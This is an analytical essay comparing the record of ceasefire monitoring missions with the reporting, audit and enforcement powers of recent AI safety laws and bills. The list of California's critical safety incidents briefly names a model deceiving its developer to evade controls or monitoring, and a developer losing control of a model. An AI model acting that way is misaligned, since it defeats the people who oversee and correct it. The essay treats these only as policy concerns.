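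Better equipment did not solve these problems. In *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, Verjee (2025) reports joint research with Sticher which found that drones and cameras expanded the mission's view but had little effect on the parties' behaviour. Verjee also thinks that surveillance can prompt new violations. A party can defy the monitors at little risk by shooting out a camera, because this kills no one. Troops may break the ceasefire to test what the sensors can detect, and trying to evade or disable the sensors may make them better at fighting. Verjee found signs of this in Ukraine but leaves open how common it was.

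### Reports that named no culprit

Most OSCE field missions report to governments about once a month, but the mission in Ukraine published a report nearly every day. By the time it suspended monitoring in March 2022, it had issued at least 2,887 public reports, 2,432 of them daily. The country chairing the OSCE cleared each report before it went out.

The mission established facts but did not say which side had broken the ceasefire. On 2 October 2014, for instance, it reported two minutes of outgoing heavy machine-gun fire from the direction of the town of Shchastya. A reader who knew the military positions might have worked out who was shooting, but a government can dismiss a reader's conclusion more easily than an official finding.

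*Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022) gives three explanations for the mission's weakness: its mandate was limited and open to conflicting interpretations, it could not attribute violations, and nobody acted when violations occurred. The interviews most strongly support the last explanation. A former member told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the number of recorded violations didn't matter without political follow-up. The OSCE also acknowledges that offenders faced few consequences even when its own mission's monitors had clear evidence.

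Governments responded to the continued fighting by sending more monitors, which Friedrich and Mackiewicz regard as a way to feel they were doing something. In terms of the deterrence condition, this raised the chance of detection while the chance of follow-on action stayed close to zero.

The European Union tied its economic sanctions on Russia to the full implementation of the Minsk agreements. But it did not tighten or relax them in response to the violations in the daily reports, so commanders had no reason to fear the next day's report. Friedrich and Mackiewicz suggest that a future agreement could trigger sanctions automatically once violations pass a set threshold.

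It is less clear that attribution would have helped, and it would probably have mattered only if somebody had been ready to act on it. Friedrich and Mackiewicz think it could have forced some accountability on Russia. They quote Verjee's view that it might have shown the parties that violations had consequences, though it would probably have made the monitors' work harder. But Russia denied being a party to the conflict and presented itself in some of the talks as a mediator, so a report that blamed an armed group in Donetsk would still have left it room to deny responsibility. Western governments also had their own intelligence and did not need the OSCE to tell them who supplied the weapons.

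The parties also argued over the reports. A former senior mission official saw this as a good sign, because it meant the parties took the reports seriously. But arguing about violations could also be a way to delay. Russia repeatedly raised individual incidents, even in calls between heads of state, which took time away from political questions and supported its claim that Ukraine was the one breaking the agreement.

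### Did the mission restrain the fighting?

The OSCE calls it "indisputable" that the mission's presence helped keep violence in check. *The OSCE and peacekeeping track record and outlook* (Tanner, 2022) describes the mission as one of the organisation's few recent success stories. These assessments are not independent, since Tanner led the team that produced the OSCE's study.

Neither work can compare the front with a similar one that had no monitors. After the battle for the town of Debaltseve in early 2015, there were no more large offensives until 2022. The monitors may have helped prevent them, but so may Western sanctions, the balance of forces, or a Russian preference for keeping the conflict frozen. Officials told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that Russia could step up the fighting whenever it liked and often did so before talks.

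Several times a year, typically before Easter, the harvest or the start of school, the parties promised again to respect the ceasefire. Each time, violations fell for a while and then gradually rose again. The monitors were present throughout, so their presence alone cannot explain the changes. The OSCE infers that the sides could keep the ceasefire when they had the political will. The monitors may still have helped the quiet periods last by telling each side that the other was holding its fire.

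The evidence is better for what the mission achieved with small local truces, which its staff called "windows of silence". Both sides agreed to stop shooting in one place long enough for workers to repair a power line or a water main. The OSCE estimates that such repairs benefited hundreds of thousands of people on both sides of the front. In 2019, after troops pulled back at Stanytsia Luhanska, workers rebuilt the broken footbridge at the only civilian crossing in the Luhansk region. In *Localized Ceasefires* (2025), Mackiewicz argues that such truces became an essential tool even though the original mandate did not provide for them.

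The repair truces also avoided most of the problems of the wider ceasefire. Each covered a small area for a short time, so both sides knew exactly what they had promised. Neither side had much to gain from shooting at a repair crew, and doing so might have left its own civilians without water. The mission arranged these truces by negotiating with both sides, so their success is stronger evidence for the value of its mediation than for the value of its reports. Commanders might have been less willing to deal with monitors who had publicly blamed them the week before.

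Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The monitors withdrew in some disorder, and Russia blocked the renewal of their mandate at the end of March. Authorities in Russian-occupied areas detained several of the mission's Ukrainian employees, and Russian shelling killed another in Kharkiv.

Unarmed civilians could not be expected to prevent an invasion. Friedrich and Mackiewicz make the more serious criticism that the mission helped to stabilise "a violent status quo" by letting governments believe they were dealing with the conflict. They are describing a kind of legitimation, though of a failing peace process rather than of either army. Their criticism is hard to test because nobody knows whether those governments would have done more without the mission.

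Friedrich and Mackiewicz would still consider a new mission if negotiators agreed on penalties before it started. It would have to monitor a much longer line. *Enabling Peace* (2026), by the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, puts the present front line at more than 1,000 kilometres, compared with 482 kilometres for the line negotiators drew in September 2014. GCSP expects technology to reduce the number of monitors needed, but the technology would help only with detecting violations, not with responding to them.

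### How reports affect the people they describe

Verjee's dissertation includes a study, first published in 2024, of how monitors' reports influence the parties. The study draws on archives and interviews with more than 100 monitors, and compares missions in Kosovo and South Sudan because they had so little in common.

The OSCE's Kosovo Verification Mission worked from late 1998 to March 1999, during the conflict between Yugoslavia and the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA). At its peak it had more than a thousand monitors, all foreign. It wrote at least 91 daily reports but published none. South Sudan has had three successive missions since its civil war began in late 2013, and the warring parties took part in the monitoring. These missions were much smaller, and at first they too kept their reports private. Verjee advised the mediators in South Sudan before the government expelled him.

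According to Verjee, ceasefire monitors' reports influence how people understand a conflict, give the parties opportunities to comply or defy, and show the limits of what the monitors can see or are willing to mention.

The first of these effects comes from small choices of wording. In early January 1999, a report from Kosovo linked individual murders to a wider sense of unease. The next day's report called the situation calm without qualification, although people were still dying. In South Sudan, monitors wrote that widespread sexual violence showed a "complete lack of discipline" among the troops. Other researchers believe that commanders used rape as a weapon, in which case the soldiers may have been obeying orders. A party that prefers one version has a reason to lobby the monitors for it.

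A request in a monitors' report gives the parties an occasion to comply, because the monitors will report again soon and almost have to say whether they got what they asked for. In January 1999, after the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) released eight captured Yugoslav soldiers, the monitors reported that they now expected the Yugoslav army to send its reinforcements back to barracks. The ceasefire agreement did not require this. The agreement promised the monitors freedom of movement but did not mention prisons, so they asked in a report for access to every detention site. In mid-February, the KLA let them into one.

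Monitors in South Sudan also turned broad promises into specific tasks. They asked the parties for the size of their forces, the coordinates of their positions and the telephone numbers of local commanders. When 32 child soldiers were released in July 2019, the monitors urged others to follow the example. Such requests could partly make up for the kind of vague agreement that caused so much trouble in Ukraine.

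But a report can also show a party how to cause trouble. In March 1999, monitors helped escort an aid convoy in northern Kosovo, and Yugoslav police threatened to obstruct later ones. Verjee suggests that by including the threat in a report on the whole province, the mission may have taught the police that monitors cared a great deal about aid, perhaps more than about things with greater military value. In South Sudan, monitors announced in 2019 that they had to distinguish the war from cattle raiding and traditional rivalries. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives an excuse to any commander who can pass off an attack as a cattle raid.

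In October 2022, soldiers at Wunaliet, a site in South Sudan where troops were supposed to assemble, refused to let ceasefire monitors in. The monitors reported that nobody from the mission had visited for 20 months and that the mission's letter of complaint had gone unanswered. This is the clearest example of a report that exposed the monitors' own weakness, since readers could infer that monitors rarely visited and that little happened to people who turned them away.

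Armed groups can learn as much from what monitors leave out as from what they report. Armed groups in South Sudan used child soldiers throughout the war, but the monitors issued their first report on this nine months into the conflict and their second nearly six months later. A commander might have concluded that the monitors could not find child soldiers or did not much care about them.

These examples show what a party could have learned more clearly than what any party did. Verjee acknowledges that having an opportunity does not mean taking it. Most of the evidence comes from monitors and their files, not from the commanders whose reasoning is in question. The Yugoslav police made their threat before the mission reported it, and the KLA may have had other reasons to open its prison. The study therefore establishes risks but does not show how often they lead to violations. Monitors also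 face an awkward choice, because if they disclose gaps in their coverage, parties that want to cheat learn about those gaps too.

### Two killings in Kosovo

The Kosovo mission sometimes named a culprit in public. On 15 January 1999, government forces killed about 45 Kosovo Albanians in and around the village of Račak. The head of the mission, the American diplomat William Walker, went there the next day and, in front of journalists, accused those forces of a massacre. Yugoslavia ordered Walker to leave the country, then suspended the order under international pressure.

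Ten days after the killings at Račak, gunmen killed a group of people at Rakovina, and the monitors heard about it within days. The government blamed a traffic accident. The mission had publicly assigned blame for Račak, but it did not rebut this implausible explanation, and its internal reports did not return to the case.

Račak had consequences because powerful governments were already prepared to act. NATO had threatened air strikes in October 1998, before Yugoslavia accepted the monitors. The massacre added to the pressure for peace talks, which opened in France in February. When the talks failed, the monitors left, and NATO began bombing on 24 March. Walker's accusation was only one of many causes of the bombing, but few monitors' findings have been followed by such drastic action.

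Even so, the threat did not stop the violence while the monitors were there. The Yugoslav government may have doubted that NATO would act, or may have valued control of Kosovo more than it feared being bombed. Under the deterrence condition, even a large loss is not enough if the gain from misconduct is larger. The prospect of intervention could also have given the KLA a reason to provoke government forces, since each atrocity would have strengthened the case for air strikes.

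### Aceh, where both sides had made a bargain

The ceasefire mission in Aceh, a province at the northern end of Sumatra, is the usual example of one that worked. In August 2005, after nearly thirty years of war, Indonesia's government and the separatist Free Aceh Movement signed a peace agreement in Helsinki. The European Union, five Southeast Asian countries, Norway and Switzerland sent a little over 200 unarmed monitors, who stayed until December 2006.

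The agreement gave the monitors specific commitments to check. Between September and December 2005, the rebels handed in 840 usable weapons in four stages, while the government withdrew more than 31,000 soldiers and police on a matching timetable. The monitors counted the weapons and confirmed the departures. If either side fell short, the other, rather than the monitors, could respond by halting its own next step, so neither had to trust the other for more than one stage at a time.

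The head of the mission could also issue a binding ruling when the two sides could not settle a dispute about the agreement, a power that a report-only body lacks. The mission had no troops to enforce its rulings, so this power still depended on the two sides' willingness to accept them.

An earlier truce in the same province suggests how much the bargain mattered. The government and the rebels agreed to it in December 2002, and it also had monitors, some of them from Thailand and the Philippines. It collapsed within six months, and the government declared martial law. By 2005, a military offensive had weakened the rebels, Indonesia had a new president, and the tsunami of December 2004 had killed well over 100,000 people in Aceh. The rebels gave up their demand for independence in return for self-government and an amnesty, issues the earlier truce had not settled.

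The 2005 monitors probably made it easier for two willing parties to carry out a deal. But nobody can tell from this history whether the deal would have survived without them, or whether the same mission could have saved the 2002 truce.

### Syria and the charge of giving cover

Syria's government admitted observers from the Arab League in December 2011, nine months into its violent suppression of an uprising. The mission grew to about 165 people. Its head was Mohammed al-Dabi, a Sudanese general who had served a government accused of atrocities in Darfur. After a short first visit to Homs, a city the army had been shelling, al-Dabi told reporters he had seen "nothing frightening". Because the observers relied on the Syrian government for their security, officials could influence where the observers went and who dared to speak to them.

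Opposition activists accused the mission of giving the government cover and time. One observer resigned and called it a farce. In January 2012, the US ambassador to the United Nations, Susan Rice, said a senior UN official had told the Security Council that about 400 people had died since the observers arrived, or 40 a day, a much higher rate than before. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states then withdrew their observers, and the League suspended the mission at the end of the month.

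The observers did not necessarily cause the rise in killings, because the conflict was already turning into a civil war and the death rate might have risen just as fast without them. Whether the mission bought time also depends on what outsiders would otherwise have done. Russia and China had vetoed a Security Council resolution on Syria in October 2011, before any observers arrived, so the Council was unlikely to take strong action anyway. The evidence of legitimation is stronger, because Al-Dabi's remarks gave the government a favourable quotation from an apparently independent witness.

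The United Nations tried again in Syria in April 2012 with up to 300 unarmed military observers to monitor a ceasefire negotiated by the envoy Kofi Annan. On 25 May, attackers killed 108 people at Houla, 49 of them children. Observers reached the site the next day and found evidence of tank and artillery fire. Only the government had such weapons there. The Security Council condemned its shelling of a residential area, and several Western countries expelled Syrian diplomats within days.

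This mission was harder to accuse of whitewashing because its findings damaged the government, but it still could not stop the war. The observers suspended their patrols in mid-June because of the danger. The Security Council had credible evidence and the power to act, but its members disagreed about using it. In July, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that threatened sanctions, and the mission closed in August.

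### What the cases have in common

| Mission | Consent | Access | Public attribution | Follow-on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2014–22 | Any OSCE state, including Russia, could block renewal | Poor outside government-held areas and along part of the border | None | Very little that depended on the reports |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | Yugoslavia accepted under threat of air strikes | Broad on paper, with refusals at detention sites | Occasional, as at Račak | Pressure for talks, then bombing |
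| South Sudan, since 2014 | The parties agreed and took part | Repeated refusals | In some reports, which were private at first | Little or none in the examples above |
| Aceh, 2005–06 | Both parties wanted the agreement | Wide | The head of mission could rule on disputes | Each side could halt its own next step |
| Syria, Arab League, 2011–12 | The government accepted under regional pressure | Dependent on government security | Weak and disputed | Gulf states withdrew their observers |
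| Syria, UN, 2012 | The government and rebels nominally accepted a ceasefire | Fighting often blocked patrols | Partial, as at Houla | Expelled diplomats, but vetoed sanctions |

The parties' consent is a better guide to a mission's success than public attribution of violations, provided that consent means wanting the ceasefire and not merely tolerating the observers. Walker named the culprits at Račak, and the war got worse. Monitors in Ukraine named nobody but still arranged useful local truces. Yugoslavia and Syria let monitors in under pressure and went on fighting. In Aceh and in Ukraine's local truces, both sides expected to gain from stopping the fighting.

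Responses to reported violations seem to have worked best when the parties could apply them to each other in small steps. Outside governments did too little in Ukraine, disagreed over Syria, and in Kosovo went from threats to a bombing campaign. None of these missions had a modest penalty that was prompt and reliable enough to make a commander hesitate before a single violation, so the cases cannot show how well such a penalty would work.

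Six missions are too few to measure the effect of any one feature. Aceh differed from the others in its settlement, access, timetable and the powers of its monitors, and any of these could explain the result. These cases are also famous partly because they ended dramatically, and a small mission that prevented a few skirmishes would attract fewer researchers.

A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Ukraine shows that frequent, accurate and public reports are not always enough to make armed groups comply, but the local truces there show that monitors can be useful even if they cannot punish or accuse anyone.

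Comparisons within a single mission could provide stronger evidence, because they hold the war and the parties constant. Researchers could compare places where the OSCE installed cameras with similar places where it did not, before and after installation, and check whether the shooting moved to nearby stretches of the front. They would need a measure of violence that did not come from the cameras. Otherwise a new camera would seem to increase violations by recording shots that nobody had counted before.

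## What laws and proposals let AI auditors and incident bodies do

In Ukraine, governments had not agreed beforehand what would happen when monitors recorded a ceasefire violation. Legislators writing AI laws can decide on the consequences of violations in advance. They can require developers to report accidents, set fines for those that don't, and let an official stop a dangerous model. These powers are separate, so a state may be able to fine a company for hiding an accident but not to stop the model that caused it.

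### State laws that punish silence

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large developers. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

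All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, a legal category with four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

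The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

California's definition of a reportable incident leaves out most near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to the state. Only the definition's clause on deception clearly covers events that harm nobody.

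The public learns little from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that combines incidents and removes names. Officials may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them. For a company that just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue. If hiding an incident would protect a $50 million contract, the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. It might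 still report because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or its own employees, whom the law protects if they raise certain safety concerns.

SB 53 does not let the state stop a model, and it does not require an outside audit. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they may report that they used none.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, it would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the ban. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million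 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 is a third law of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for a federal bill groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety.

### The European Union can also withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

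The Act does not say how many days "undue delay" means. A code of practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025 and which companies may sign to help show that they comply, has deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
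| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They would have to report stolen model weights within five days in Europe, whereas California would not require a report until someone was hurt.

The code also commits signatories to give the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model. They also agree to let independent outsiders test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified testers. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the AI Office does not have to publish incident reports.

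Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The AI Office receives reports much as California's emergency office does, but it is part of the Commission, which has these powers.

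A recall order would apply only to the European market. A company could obey it and keep selling the model in other countries, or using it internally there, which would be large-scale displacement.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but by early December 2026 it had three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

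The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July version, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan, a Democrat, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one. The revision keeps the outside verifiers and the power to block a model. Its biggest known change is to the July bill's proposed ban on new state rules for frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The detailed provisions described here come from the July bill and could change in the revision's final text.

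The July bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, including any theft of model weights and any loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would cover many near misses.

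The middle tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They also need a framework for managing catastrophic risk and an annual audit of whether they follow it. A redacted version of the audit report becomes public, and the report also goes to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who has asked for such reports.

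The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These developers must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether a developer's safety practices are good enough. An auditor who checks only compliance could pass a developer that follows a weak framework, whereas an IVO must assess whether the framework works. It can see unredacted records at any time, and King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that it would report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously every six months. The developer could not soften a report before the government saw it.

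IVOs judge developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to determine than whether someone stuffed a ballot box. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results because they disagree about how much good the model would do, and a developer could use that disagreement to dispute an unfavourable report.

An IVO cannot suspend work on a model or block its release itself. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding again that the danger exists. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. The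 penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per day, and wilful violation is a crime.

The fine for breaking the reporting or verification rules is up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that failed to report one incident for a year could owe as much as $365 million, while in California the maximum for one violation would be $1 million no matter how long it lasted. The ceasefire missions in Ukraine, Kosovo and Syria had no penalty that could start small and grow until the violation ended.

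The bill is weaker when an IVO finds a developer's practices inadequate but the danger is not imminent. The emergency power does not apply, and Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards that the developer could have violated. The IVO can recommend corrections. If the developer makes only some of them, the outcome may depend largely on the Under Secretary's rules and on how much the developer minds having an unfavourable report on file.

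King supports the bill but has found two ways a developer could escape its strictest tier. A company that spends far more than $10 billion before it earns much revenue would not count as very large, because it has to pass both thresholds. And the Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally capable models with less computing could fall outside the law altogether.

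### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations, but it goes well beyond reporting by requiring developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

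Under the FRONTIER Act, a model stays in use unless the Secretary acts, so an official who is busy, unsure or under political pressure leaves it running. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, so *a* in the deterrence condition no longer depends on somebody deciding to respond to a bad report. However, delay can also block safe models, and officials may come under heavy pressure to approve models quickly.

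The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They first released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

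Testing models before internal use would block one route to displacement. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

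The Secretary could issue emergency orders halting a model almost immediately after the draft became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. At the 2026 pace of releases, developers could put out several generations of models before the evaluators arrived.

Some auditing may start sooner, without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had argued that voluntary arrangements were not enough, writing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards, since in their view even good information will fall short if the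 government cannot enforce anything.

### Four levels of audit

Legislators can require an audit without saying how deep it should go. Brundage and colleagues try to define that depth with four AI Assurance Levels.

In a level 1 audit, the auditor looks mainly at a particular AI system over a limited time and takes much of what the company says as given. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions and protects its models from theft. At level 3, the auditor would take still less for granted. Only level 4 could rule out significant deception, and it would probably require continuous verification by methods that do not depend on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term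 goal for the leading ones.

Auditors get more access at higher levels of audit. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. An auditor who sees only the models that a company chooses to show cannot tell whether there are others. Computing records could help, because a large training run that appears nowhere else may indicate a model the company has not disclosed.

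Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire. Unlike an election, which is over when observers give their verdict, a model can change within days of an audit. Under their proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically once those assumptions fail. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

Brundage and colleagues say much less about what should happen to a developer that does badly in an audit, and none of the proposal's eight recommended next steps would penalise one. They leave the response to the audit report's readers, and hope to give them reasons to act. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence, and insurers could take audits into account. A developer that failed an audit might lose government contracts or pay more for insurance. But a developer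 with plenty of private customers could ignore the report unless those customers read it and cared about the findings.

### Which of these bodies are report-only

The table compares the laws and proposals by what an outside body can see, what it can say and who can act. A dash marks points that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills leaves open.

| Law or proposal | Access | Host consent | Publication | Attribution | Follow-on action |
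|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whatever the developer reports; no right to inspect | Not needed, but the developer decides what counts as an incident | Anonymous annual summary from 2027 | Only if the attorney general sues | Fines up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop a model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly what the developer reports | Not needed, with the same weakness | Annual report | Mainly if the attorney general sues | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to stop a model |
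| EU AI Act and code | Reports and documents; the Commission can demand access to the model | Not needed, though signing the code is voluntary | Summaries, where necessary | The Commission can find a provider in breach | Fines up to 3% of turnover; power to restrict or recall a model |
| FRONTIER Act (details from July) | Unredacted records at any time for IVOs | The developer must accept an IVO but chooses which one | Redacted compliance audits | Audit reports concern a named developer | Daily fines; emergency orders against imminent danger |
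| MONITOR Act | Assessment by IVOs | Needed only in that a developer can choose not to seek approval | — | — | The government can refuse to approve a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Not needed | — | — | The Secretary can block a model; liability to third parties |
| Brundage and colleagues | Non-public information, increasing with the level | Needed unless a law, buyer or insurer insists | Summary or redacted report | Findings concern a named developer | Whatever boards, buyers, insurers and regulators decide |

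The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose are the clearest example of a report-only body. They can investigate thoroughly and publish at least part of what they find, but any consequences come from others. California's Office of Emergency Services is also report-only, but it has fewer powers than an election observer because it cannot carry out its own inspections. New York's office is similar, but it will act more like a regulator.

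The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act also only report, but they report to someone with the power to act. The ceasefire monitors in Kosovo arguably did too, since NATO was threatening air strikes while they reported, but the bill specifies who has to act, on what evidence and within what limits. Under the MONITOR Act, an unfavourable assessment could keep a model off the market, so the verifier would have considerable influence even though the government would make the decision. The EU's AI Office and the regulator in the SAFE AI Act can do more than report.

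Evidence about observers with no enforcement power behind them therefore applies most directly to voluntary audits and the reporting provisions of the state laws, and only partly to the federal bills. The texts of the laws already in force show what they allow, not how they performed in 2026.

### Developers who choose and pay their own auditors

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets a large developer choose its own compliance auditor. Very large developers likewise choose their IVO from those with a licence. The bill bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but permits the developer to pay the auditor's fee. An auditor that wants the same fee next year has a financial interest in staying on good terms with the developer.

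King thinks competition will help, because AI developers would not want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Competition may well keep verifiers quick and cheap. But the developers are the customers, and one with something to hide might prefer a verifier that is fast, competent and easily satisfied. The public benefits from strictness but doesn't choose the verifier. Some governments similarly prefer friendly election monitors.

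In Bolton and colleagues' model, the same incentive leads rating agencies to inflate their ratings. To address this problem in AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of all financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts so that developers cannot shop around for leniency. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

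Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. If the only record of a decision to skip a test is a memo written months later, the week before the audit, even an independent auditor can do little with it.

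### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this objection. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The rest kept the old system.

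The researchers made the changes together. They assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so that a factory could not reward a good result or punish a bad one. At a random sample of factories, independent engineers repeated the measurements on the same chimneys and pipes to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

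Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported accurately under the new rules but kept understating pollution at factories that paid them directly, so the difference can't be due to some auditors being more dishonest than others. The way auditors were hired and paid made most of them unreliable, and the new system largely corrected this within two years.

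Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction. Independent surveyors measured pollution at the end of the trial, so the result does not depend on the auditors' reports. This result is stronger than most from election observation because the researchers randomised the oversight system and measured pollution directly. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors.

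The auditors in Gujarat could only report, but the regulator that read their reports could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. It tended to reserve these penalties for extreme polluters, which probably explains why those factories cleaned up most. In a related experiment that the same researchers published in 2018, the regulator roughly doubled how often it inspected some factories. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator imposed few extra penalties, and average pollution hardly changed. As the deterrence condition predicts, better information reduced pollution when it exposed factories that the regulator was willing to punish, but did little when it exposed more small offenders.

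The trial cannot show which part of the package produced the results. If random re-checks mattered most, changing only who pays the auditor would help less than the trial suggests. Re-checks would also be harder for AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one wrote better prompts. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while the top tier of the FRONTIER Act might contain only a handful of developers. Random assignment among three or four qualified verifiers would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but developers would worry about revealing secrets to a different firm each year.

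### Would a licence be enough?

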